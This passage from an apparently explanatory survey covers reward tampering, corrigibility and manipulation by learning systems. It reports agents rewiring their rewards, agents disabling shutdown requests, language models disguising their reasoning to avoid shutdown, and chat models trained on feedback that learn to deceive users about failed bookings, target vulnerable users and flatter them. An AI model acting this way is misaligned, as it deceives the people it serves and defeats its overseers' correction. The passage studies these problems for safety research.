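An agent that cannot plan for later observations has no incentive to rig the answer, but it also has no reason to seek it. An agent that does plan for them can keep the incentive to seek the answer without the incentive to rig it only if its objective is something it can discover but not change.

### Using the answer that someone would have given

The counterfactual remedy can turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose reward is written in an envelope. If the agent has to maximise the reward that someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't influence the instruction. If it has to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the instruction itself. If it has to maximise the reward the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it can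 still write a note, but the note is no evidence of what would have been there.

The designer chooses a default policy. For each possible environment, the right reward functions are those the original learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. The agent uses its observations to work out which environment it is in.

The choice of default can decide the outcome. In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother. If it had been to walk to the father, the agent would have treated his answer as correct and, in the case in the first row of the table, fetched the stethoscope. The counterfactual agent scored well partly because Armstrong and colleagues also used its default to define the true standard.

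Armstrong and colleagues expect any learning process that people can modify while the agent is running to be riggable, so making the process uninfluenceable conflicts with being able to correct mistakes later. The designer also has to define in advance what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". The agent has to predict what would have happened under a policy it isn't following, which requires a good causal model of the people involved.

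### Tracing the routes to feedback tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses similar problems with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams mark the agent's decisions and rewards, and have an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. The agent can benefit from influencing a quantity only if a chain of arrows runs from a decision, through that quantity, to a reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to influence a quantity, but it can't establish that the agent has one.

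*Feedback tampering* means inappropriately influencing how people train or update the reward function. The child's choice of parent affects the answer he gets, which affects his reward function and, through it, his reward.

Everitt and colleagues compare agent designs in a world of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user standing on the direct route will correct the mistake if the agent passes. The agent can also alter the reward function itself. They derive the following optimal behaviour:

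| Design | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the function to reward both, then collects both |
| Judges the future by its present reward function and foresees changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its present reward function and ignores changes to it | Passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's wishes as an unknown fact ("direct learning") | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
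| Uses the reward function that a safe default policy would have led to | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent that ignores changes resembles a certainty-equivalence controller, because it acts as if its current reward function were final. It has no reason to avoid the user or seek her out, and it gets the correction only because she is on its route.

In direct learning, the reward depends on the user's real wishes, which the agent can't change. What the user says affects the reward only through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only incentive to influence her statements is to make them more informative. This result requires that the statements affect the world only through the agent, reveal nothing else about how the world works, and don't enter the reward themselves. The agent may still get information in unacceptable ways. Everitt and colleagues give the example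 of an agent that forcibly interrogates the user about her preferences.

Direct learning also has a practical weakness. The agent never observes the user's real wishes, so it can't learn from data how her statements relate to them, and the designer has to specify the relation. Designers commonly assume that people act roughly rationally towards their goals, which doesn't describe a user the agent has tricked or pressured. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this difficulty for a robot that helps a person whose goal it doesn't know. What the robot should infer from one action depends on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

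The counterfactual design avoids this problem if the agent can observe how users normally update reward functions and if users would update them the same way under the default policy. But the agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under that policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would use an uninfluenceable learning process but ignore possible changes to that process, so that the user could replace it if it went wrong.

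Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) offer a more practical method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The user gives feedback on an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes, so an action that corrupts feedback can't systematically increase its own approval. They show that this method gives the right incentives for a natural class of corruptions and works in complex simulated 3D environments.

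### Changing the person without changing the reward function

One reader's comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* disputes that uninfluenceability prevents manipulation. Suppose the reward function measures how much the agent's teacher smiles, and the agent can't alter that function. The learning process is then trivially uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The objection is correct, because uninfluenceability is a narrow guarantee. It rules out some ways of gaining by influencing the reward function, but it doesn't stop the agent from drugging the teacher to score higher on a fixed one.

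*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that an assistant that shares a user's goal can still have a reason to hide information from her if she makes more mistakes when she has all of it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, question whether there is always one right reward function to learn. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but would want them if he came to believe them. An AI that maximises his total satisfaction, judged by his preferences at each moment, accepts a loss of 100 to convert him because it then gains 100 at every later step. Judging outcomes by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but if he already believed the theories at the start, the AI would work to keep him believing them.

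Their example of Derek is a problem for the counterfactual remedy. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it without encouragement, and he would hate being one. The preferences he would have had without the AI favour poetry, so an AI that follows them pushes him into a life he will dislike, even though it can't influence the standard it follows. The remedy also prevents the AI from helping people improve on the preferences they would otherwise have had.

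Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most careful objective accepts only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person might come to have. In Bob's case, the only such policy is to do nothing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to change from one round to the next, and also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist in an adaptive setting.

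Recent work has also extended the causal-diagram approach. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists applications to deception, manipulation and recommender systems that polarise their users politically. *MONA* (2025) applies the test for chains of arrows to a short-sighted training method.

Better reasoning under uncertainty doesn't remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent that plans optimally over its belief states will rewire its reward if it can and if doing so yields more reward than any legitimate course of action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even an AI that had no opportunity to tamper during training might later work out which mechanism had been producing its rewards, and only then consider tampering with it.

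In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to make agents accept corrections without first working out what they should learn. Suppose an agent can reach a target worth 10, but on the direct route it has a 50% chance of being asked to shut down. A detour lets it disable the request but lowers the reward by 1. Taking the direct route and shutting down if asked is worth 5 on average, so the agent prefers the detour, which is worth 9.

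Hudson first lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, which makes the direct route worth 10 and removes the reason to take the detour. He then changes the reward. The agent immediately receives what its action would have been worth if it had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, going direct and accepting earns 10.1, going direct and refusing earns 10, and the detour earns at most 9.1, so the agent takes the direct route and accepts the request.

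He proves that this works for nearly any goal without reducing performance relative to other goals that accept corrections. In his gridworld experiments, agents given standard training resisted correction, while agents trained with the transformed goals did not. Adding the idea to language models' prompts also greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown. An agent might still block requests if it lost nothing by doing so, so designers have to attach at least a small penalty to interference. The method also gives an agent no reason to seek correction, though the agent would accept any correction it happened to receive.

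## Robots that test people in order to learn about them

A robot that works among people may do a fixed task badly because it doesn't know what someone intends. For example, a car that needs to change lanes can't see whether the driver beside it has noticed it. It can wait for her behaviour to show this, or it can do something to prompt a reaction. If the test doesn't change how attentive she is, the car benefits through what it learns, as the hire-car driver does by pressing the brake pedal. But a test can also endanger or change a person, and she may have reasons to react misleadingly.

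### A car that nudges into the next lane

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, programmed a simulated car to run such tests. The car sees the positions and speeds *x* of both vehicles, but not the other driver's internal state φ, which is either "attentive" or "distracted". After its own action *r* and the driver's reaction *h*, it updates its belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

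*b′*(φ) is proportional to *b*(φ) × P(*h* | *x*, *r*, φ)

The last factor comes from a model in which the driver has her own reward function, and reactions with lower reward are exponentially less likely. The researchers learned this function from demonstrations in a driving simulator. For the distracted driver, they reduced the weight on avoiding collisions.

At each step, the car plans a few moments ahead to maximise the expected value of:

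H(*b*) − H(*b′*) + λ × task reward

H is the entropy of the car's belief, which is 1 bit when the two states are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The weight λ sets how much the task, including avoiding collisions, counts relative to gaining information.

Suppose that the two states are equally likely, and that a nudge towards her lane makes an attentive driver slow down 90% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time. The car's estimate of the probability that she is attentive then rises to 0.82 if she slows and drops to 0.11 if she doesn't, and the entropy of its belief falls by 0.40 bits on average. If the car stays in its lane, and the chances of slowing are 20% for an attentive driver and 10% for a distracted one, the average fall is only 0.01 bits.

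Sadigh and colleagues compared this car with one whose only goal was to avoid collisions and which updated its belief about the driver from whatever it observed. In two highway situations, the probing car nudged into the driver's lane or braked in front of her. In a third, at an intersection, it inched forward. With simulated drivers, the probing car's belief was more accurate in all three situations, while the observing car sometimes classified distracted drivers as attentive and vice versa.

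Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simulator, either watching the road or playing a game on a phone. Averaged over both cars, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for the attentive drivers and 0.34 for the distracted ones. The probing car was more accurate with both groups. As it learned that a driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less, or backed away from the intersection.

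This is good evidence that probing reveals more, but Sadigh and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the belief and did not claim that the car drove better overall. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) does report better overall performance than a passive learner, though only in simulation.

### Probing only as far as it pays

The entropy term, like the information reward in active inference, rewards the car even for learning useless facts, such as whether a driver it will never have to pass is attentive. The designer also has to choose λ by hand.

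In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hu and Fisac (2022) avoid both problems by leaving out the information term. They call methods with such a term *explicit* dual control, and their own method *implicit*. It approximates the Bellman equation over belief states, so the robot probes only as much as probing improves its expected results. The unknowns can be continuous, such as how distracted a driver is, or discrete, such as which lane she prefers.

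The approximation has three parts:

- A Gaussian distribution replaces the driver's range of possible reactions, which gives simple formulas for updating the belief.
- A tree of sampled futures replaces the average over everything that might happen. Each branch has its own belief and its own later actions.
- The tree branches only for the first few steps. After that, the planner extends each branch without further learning from observations, which keeps the number of branches manageable.

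The planner optimises the actions on all branches together. Adjusting the first action changes the positions and probabilities of the branches, so the planner can compare a nudge that would distinguish attentive from distracted drivers with one that would not. An ordinary scenario tree has fixed branches, so a planner using one can prepare for different kinds of driver but does not account for the information gained from an action that would reveal which kind is present.

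Hu and Fisac compared their implicit planner in simulated traffic with an explicit one, a certainty-equivalence controller, a scenario-tree planner without the dual effect, and a planner based on game theory. They ran 100 trials for each setting of each planner. The implicit and explicit planners, which both probe, had a better trade-off between driving cost and collisions than the other three, and the implicit planner had consistently lower costs than the explicit one. The implicit planner's collision rate stayed below 15% even at its least conservative setting, though that is still far too high for a real road.

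In one trial, the implicit planner overtook the other car in six seconds. The game-based planner was still behind after ten and had not inferred that the driver would make room. The certainty-equivalence controller drove unsafely. The simulated drivers followed the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planner used to predict them, so real drivers would probably be harder to predict.

Planning took 0.48 seconds per step with one other person and 4.03 seconds with three, while each step lasted 0.2 seconds. The certainty-equivalence controller took 0.33 and 0.78 seconds, respectively.

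### Uncertainty that also widens the safety margin

A planner that probes a driver to learn about her can get too close to her. *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) links probing and safe distance through a quantity called clarity, which is 1 divided by (1 + the variance of the planner's belief about the driver). Low clarity adds a penalty to the objective, which encourages probing, and also raises the safety margin that the car must keep in the worst 5% or 10% of cases.

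They prove that, apart from errors in solving the problem, the extra cost the car accepts for information at each planning step is at most the weight on the penalty times (1 − clarity). This limit is half the weight when the variance is 1 and 9% of the weight when it is 0.1, so probing fades as the variance falls, without a rule for when to stop.

To see what each part contributed, Wang and colleagues removed them in turn, across 2,880 simulated merges and crossings:

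| Planner | Success | Collisions | Average time | Final clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s | 0.61 |
| Fixed safety margin, no probing | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s | 0.58 |
| Probing, margin ignores clarity | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s | 0.72 |
| Probing, margin depends on clarity | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s | 0.85 |

The planner in the second row behaves much like a cautious controller. It had the fewest collisions, but it was the slowest and learned the least about the other driver, even less than the certainty-equivalence planner. The full planner was much faster and succeeded more often, with a slightly higher collision rate.

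Wang and colleagues also tested adapted versions of earlier planners, with 500 merges each. Success rates were 86.6% for a planner in the style of Sadigh and colleagues, 91.4% for one based on Hu and Fisac's method, and 94.6% for the new planner. The last two had eight collisions (1.6%) and six (1.2%), a difference that chance could easily explain. All these tests involved one simulated driver whose character stayed the same throughout.

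### A robot that leaves the revealing step to the person

A robot can probe a person's goals without getting in the way. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) look for "critical decision points", situations in which people with different goals would act differently next. In their cooking task, a robot and a person take turns preparing one of 30 recipes, and only the person knows which. If the robot is unsure whether she is making oatmeal or a parfait, it fetches a spoon, which both recipes need. That leaves her to fetch either the salt or the sugar, and her choice reveals the recipe.

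The robot weighs how useful an action is across all the recipes against how much it helps tell them apart. In simulation, a recipe took 18.7 steps on average, and this robot and its simulated partner needed 0.7 extra steps. A robot that maximised information gain, following Sadigh and colleagues, needed 7.0 extra steps because it committed too early to actions that suited only some recipes. A method that inferred the goal without steering the person needed 11.0 extra steps.

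The same idea also worked against an opponent in a game of hide-and-seek. The seeker shows itself so that the hider tries to evade it, then moves out of view and watches which way the hider goes at the next decision point. With real robots, the seeker took 27 time steps to catch the hider. It took 39 more steps when it explored at random, and 24 more when it only chased the hider.

Ghose and colleagues played the human parts themselves in the tests with real robots, so it is still unclear how well the method works with people who don't know about it. The method also requires the robot to have a complete list of possible goals and the person to keep the same goal throughout.

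### Why an uncertain assistant asks

A person's state matters to the driving robots only because it affects their own task. In an assistance game, the task is to satisfy the person's preferences. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and an assistant share a reward function, but only the person can observe the parameters that specify what she wants. Earlier studies mostly allowed about ten or fewer possible preferences, while *AssistanceZero* works with around 10⁴⁰⁰.

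A robot has reason to ask a person a question when the value of the information exceeds the bother of asking. Suppose a household robot has to serve a guest tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 10, the wrong one is worth nothing, and bothering her with a question subtracts 1. If the robot thinks there is a 60% chance she prefers tea, serving tea is worth 6 and asking first is worth 9. It should ask whenever that probability is between 10% and 90%, and otherwise serve the drink she is more likely to prefer.

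Training can lead an agent to test people. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), an assistant that was unsure about an object moved into its partner's field of view and watched the response. Ten people unfamiliar with the research each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 alone, and scored significantly higher with the assistant. They did worse than the simulated partners the assistants had trained with.

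The guest has no reason to mislead the robot, because both want the same outcome. She may act in a way that makes her preference clearer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* therefore measures how well the pair does together. The person learns which action to take for each preference. The assistant sees only that action and learns how to respond to it.

### When the test changes the person

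The robot's reasoning changes if the test can alter the preference. Suppose the guest prefers tea and the robot knows it. Its tea is worth 6 to a tea drinker, and its coffee is worth 10 to a coffee drinker and nothing to a tea drinker. A free sample of coffee would turn half of all tea drinkers into coffee drinkers. A robot that scores itself by her preference at the time of serving expects 8 if it offers the sample and 6 if it doesn't, so it offers the sample. But the sample lowers the expected value from 6 to 3 when scored by her original preference.

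The robot learns nothing it needs by offering the sample, and its advantage disappears when it is judged by the original standard, so its gain comes through the objective. Recommenders that shift their users' preferences gain in the same way. The robot can expect its belief to move in one direction, as with brakes that wear down under testing.

In traffic, the car's objective does not depend on what the other driver wants, so any gain or loss from changing her would come from what happens on the road. Sadigh and colleagues mention that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a robot probes her. Drivers might instead yield sooner if they learned that robot cars keep nudging until someone gives way, and the cars would benefit even if they already knew every driver's style.

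None of the driving planners described above would deliberately pursue that benefit, because their models treat the driver's character as fixed or as changing for reasons unrelated to the robot. Hu and Fisac leave the robot's effect on the person's hidden state to future work. Selecting cars by their results could still produce ones that intimidate people, for example if a company tuned its fleet by how quickly the cars merged.

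The problem is greater when a car talks to its own driver. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) points out that when a car explains its manoeuvres or prepares a driver to take control, it helps shape the behaviour it observes. A driver who answers promptly may be alert only because the car has just spoken to her. Feng proposes judging such systems by whether drivers understand them, rely on them appropriately and can act in time.

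### People who steer the learner

A person who knows that someone is learning from her behaviour can choose it for its effect on the learner. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study this in a repeated game between a leader, whose action is *u*, and a follower, whose action is *v*. Only the follower knows his type ζ. Their costs in each round are:

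Leader: (ζ − *u* − *v*)² + 2*u*² + β*v*²

Follower: (ζ − *u* − *v*)² + *v*²

The leader and the follower both want their two actions to add up to ζ, but they disagree about how much each should contribute. The leader announces in advance how she will estimate ζ from noisy observations of the follower's actions, and how her own action will depend on the estimate and on what she observes. If her estimate is right, the follower's best reply for that round also gives her the lowest cost she could achieve.

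The follower would rather she were wrong. When β is 1.5, he does best if she believes that his type is three times its true value. His cost per round, apart from noise, is:

(13/9)*m*² + (1/13)(*z* − 3ζ)²

Here *z* is her estimate and *m* is his distortion, the amount by which he departs from his best reply. Like a probing controller, he accepts a loss now to influence later learning, but he influences her learning rather than his own.

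The *manipulation budget* C limits the expected total of the first term over *T* rounds. Güçlü and colleagues prove that the leader's regret, in the worst case over types and with the best learning rule, is of order:

max{ log *T*, min{ C, *T* } }

The logarithmic term in the regret comes from learning from noisy data, as it does for the regulator that already knows how its inputs act. A budget smaller than log *T* doesn't change the growth rate. Above log *T*, regret grows in proportion to the budget, so a fixed budget per round makes regret proportional to *T*.

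No rule does better, because a follower can imitate another type. Suppose the leader could accurately distinguish two nearby types. A follower of one type could then behave like the other, and she would mistake him for it, which is the outcome he prefers. She therefore cannot be accurate about both types if his budget allows the imitation.

The leader can achieve the best possible rate with a simple rule: subtract the known effect of her own estimate from each observation, average the results and rescale the average. She doesn't need to know the budget or to probe, because an honest follower's actions are equally informative whatever estimate she announces.

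Even this rule can converge on a wrong estimate. If ζ is 1 and the follower adds the same distortion in every round, his best choice is about 0.18. This adds 0.05 to his cost per round but moves the leader's estimate to 1.4, which lowers his total from 0.31 to 0.25. More data will not correct her estimate, because all of it is shifted in the same direction. Her problem differs from that of the regulator that settles on a false model, which lacks the data that would refute it.

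A larger distortion budget for the follower can also help the leader. Güçlü and colleagues show this with a cruder estimation rule that uses only the latest observation and doesn't rescale it. Without distortion, the rule's estimate averages 0.46 times the true type. The follower wants a higher estimate, so a small distortion brings the estimate closer to the true type. With a budget of 0.0003 per round, the average rises to 0.48 times the true type and the leader's regret falls. With a budget of 0.01, her regret is higher than with no budget, because the distortion itself adds to her costs.

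By their formula, the benefit is at most a 0.3% reduction in regret, and it disappears once the allowance exceeds about 0.0012 per round. It also depends on the leader using a biased rule and the follower happening to push against the bias. When β is 2, distortion hurts her from the start.

People have less reason to distort their behaviour if they have to live with the distorted choices. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) consider a regulator that offers larger subsidies to people who seem to need more persuading. A commuter who likes the bus could pretend to prefer driving to get a larger subsidy, but she would have to keep driving until the regulator believed it. Araldo and colleagues prove an upper limit on what she can gain, which is lower when types of commuter are harder to tell apart. A regulator that learns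 less accurately may therefore do better. The rule that free information cannot hurt a consistent optimiser doesn't apply here, because it assumes that people behave the same way however well the learner learns.

### Which limits protect the person

Designers have limited probing mainly to prevent accidents and to limit how much it hinders the robot's own task. The task reward in Sadigh and colleagues' objective discourages collisions but does not rule them out. Hu and Fisac describe stricter options, including a *shield*, which overrides the robot's plan when danger is imminent, and a limit on the probability of a collision. But their experiments used soft constraints, which the planner can violate at a penalty.

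A shield works better if the planner accounts for it. Otherwise the robot may plan a close approach and then have to brake hard. *SHARP* (2021) includes the shield's possible future overrides in the plan, and *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) combines this approach with dual control. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) allows an exploratory action only after verifying that it is safe and within a fixed exploration budget.

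These budgets cover only the robot's own losses. Wang and colleagues' bound, for example, limits how much performance the car gives up for information, but not how much the test affects the driver who has to brake. Probing is easiest to justify when the person tested is also the one who benefits, as with the guest who answers a question to get the right drink. Another driver on the highway gets little from the test and has not agreed to it. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people would accept being probed.

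The braking test is the hardest to defend, because it is most dangerous with the distracted drivers it is meant to detect. But merging in front of a distracted driver without testing her could be worse, and human drivers also inch forward to see whether others will stop. These reasons justify a small, reversible test before a manoeuvre the car needs to make, at a distance that would be safe even if the driver never reacted, but not braking in front of someone merely to make the car's estimate more accurate.

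## Language models that learn from user feedback or from their own output

Millions of people react to a chatbot's answers, and its developer can train the next version on those reactions, so the answers help determine what that version learns. A language model can also write training examples for itself, and its old outputs can end up in text that a developer later collects from the internet.

### Where each source of gain enters the loop

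A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a *token*, a word or part of a word, from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users, which they get for free. Either way, the loop has four steps:

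1. The model answers. Gain through knowledge is available here, because a clarifying question can reveal what the user wants and an unusual answer can reveal how people rate it.
2. The user or grader responds. An answer can change her before she rates it. If it makes her easier to satisfy by changing her situation, the gain comes through the world. If it changes what she regards as a good answer, the gain comes through the objective.
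3. The responses become training data. They set the standard for later answers, so an answer that influences them also influences the standard. This is gain through the objective again, as with the child who picks which parent to ask.
4. The developer updates the model. Which behaviour the update strengthens depends on what the model did, so an agent with aims of its own could gain through the objective here too. Some experiments suggest that models may act strategically to keep training from changing them.

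Ordinary training credits an answer with the user's ratings in the same conversation, which reflect any effect the answer had on her before she gave them. It doesn't credit the answer with its effects on later training sets, so the incentives at the last two steps don't shape the model unless someone selects among whole versions of it by their results.

A model can also earn good ratings without influencing its users. If a user already likes flattery, a flattering answer scores well because the rating was a flawed measure of quality from the start. Much of the evidence about user feedback does not separate this simpler problem from real influence on users.

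### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the whole loop with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, the model held conversations, other language models played the users and rated it, and a training method called KTO made well-rated behaviour more probable and badly rated behaviour less so. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. About 128,000 opening situations fell into four groups:

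| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, stall, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | Later answers, if they had taken the action and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks and nudge them into it |
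| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the therapy and political settings, each conversation had only one exchange, and users rewarded what they already wanted to hear. The scoring was at fault, and the model didn't need to change anyone. In the advice setting, the model does influence the user, and this is gain through the world, because she acts on the advice and her experience raises her later ratings. Talking a user out of her trip is gain through the objective, because she came for a ticket but no longer wants one when she rates the model. Falsely telling her that the booking succeeded changes neither her wishes nor the booking, and it works only because she can't see the tool's error message.

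Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although KTO explores only by random sampling and the original model almost never behaved harmfully outside the advice setting. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

They then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from the description of their character and to encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sound advice. It didn't have to probe users to identify them, because the cues were already in the prompt.

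A made-up example shows why even a small minority of users can be worth targeting. Suppose that 2% of users always reward encouragement and reward sound advice one time in five. The rest reward sound advice four times in five and never reward encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns approval 78.8% of the time, and encouraging everyone earns it 2% of the time. Encouraging only the minority and giving everyone else sound advice earns the most approval, 80.4%, but a developer watching the average would see a rise of only 1.6 percentage points over giving everyone sound advice.

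### Defences that left the incentive in place

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into every round, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best.

The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which the filter was worse at recognising. Filtering removes some ways of getting a good rating, and training then finds the best of those that remain.

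The trained models often scored the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. When 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety data improved the models' scores on these tests but did not make the therapy model much safer.

A general test can miss such behaviour partly because manipulation depends heavily on the task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six frontier models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments and ranked the models in each environment by how often they manipulated. The rankings had an average correlation of only 0.055, so a model's rank in one environment barely predicts its rank in another. Stakes and instructions mattered most when a model could gain by misrepresenting what it would do later, and task difficulty mattered most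 when it could gain by misrepresenting a fact.

Williams and colleagues' evidence includes no real users, which is its largest gap. They call the advice setting unrealistic, but argue that the targeting result makes realism less important because a few users who resemble the simulated ones would be enough. This argument is reasonable for flattery and false reports, but weaker for influence that works by changing a person, since the simulation had to assume how people change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments better suited to studying that kind of influence. Participants in the United States, Britain and India talked to a model about public policy, finance or health, and the researchers measured both the model's use of manipulative techniques and changes in what participants believed and did.

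### How training amplifies agreement

The simpler problem, a faulty score, has a precise theory. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider a user who states a false belief and a model that either agrees or corrects her. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*) and rescales, where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation. If the original model agrees with probability *p*, the trained model agrees with probability:

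*p m*₁ / (*p m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀)

Here *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(β*r*) over agreeing answers, and *m*₀ is its average over correcting ones. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀.

For example, suppose the original model agrees 20% of the time and the reward model gives every agreeing answer one point more than every correction. Agreement rises to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 2. If the original model instead assigned the facts a probability close to 1 and agreed only 1% of the time, agreement would rise to 2.7% with β = 1. When optimisation is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make *m*₁ the larger even if corrections score better on average.

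Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement with the wrong answer on those questions and reduced it on the others, and both effects grew with the number of responses to choose from.

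They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers on prompts that contain a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)/β, or one point in the example. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, because optimisation would exploit an unreliable detector's errors. They have not tested this exact correction in training.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that ratings from the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophancy than ratings from independent graders, because the writer may believe a mistake that the prompt contains. If so, user feedback is worse than paid feedback even before the model has influenced the user. Williams and colleagues give another reason to prefer independent graders. A model usually has no information about the grader who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to that grader's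 weaknesses.

### Two loops with real users

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began a full rollback on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model because the other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

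OpenAI thus used user approval twice, first as a training reward and then in deciding to release the model. The release decision could not correct errors in the reward, because both relied on much the same measure. The episode is evidence of a faulty reward, but not of a model that learned to change its users. OpenAI's account gives no sign that users' preferences changed, or that such a change would have increased the model's reward.

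*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a much longer record, published by Meta, of 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team samples user conversations, has annotators rank possible replies, trains reward models on the rankings and uses those reward models to train the next version. It then compares the new version with the old one on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged.

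The exception was version 12. On conversations from users, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. With real users, the same engagement measure fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed version 12 towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably.

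This is the weakness of certainty equivalence, and the remedy resembles caution. Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning, aim for about 60%, and collect new data around each new version before going further. They also found individual user reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward. They predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but used these predictions only to help select training examples. They regard using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

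In Meta's process, reinforcement learning optimises one reply to a fixed conversation, so it doesn't reward the model for preparing the user for later replies. But the comparison with real users lasts a week and influences which training recipes the team keeps, so effects that build up over days can affect later versions. As in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, selection can expose an incentive that the training step hides. Higher engagement alone doesn't show whether this has happened, since people may return because the model is better company or because they have come to depend on it.

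### Whose judgement the training adopts

When a model can change the person who rates it, someone has to decide which of her judgements count. In their 2024 work on influenceable reward functions, Carroll and colleagues describe a person by a changing state that includes everything affecting her evaluations, such as her beliefs and moods. By their definition, an objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every optimal policy makes this state develop differently than it would if the system did nothing.

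In their view, standard RLHF resembles judging a whole conversation by the person's state at the end, because people rate answers after reading them. This can reward a system for influencing people, even over a single step. Bob, for example, would approve of having been converted to conspiracy theories, so a system rated on his approval afterwards has an incentive to convert him.

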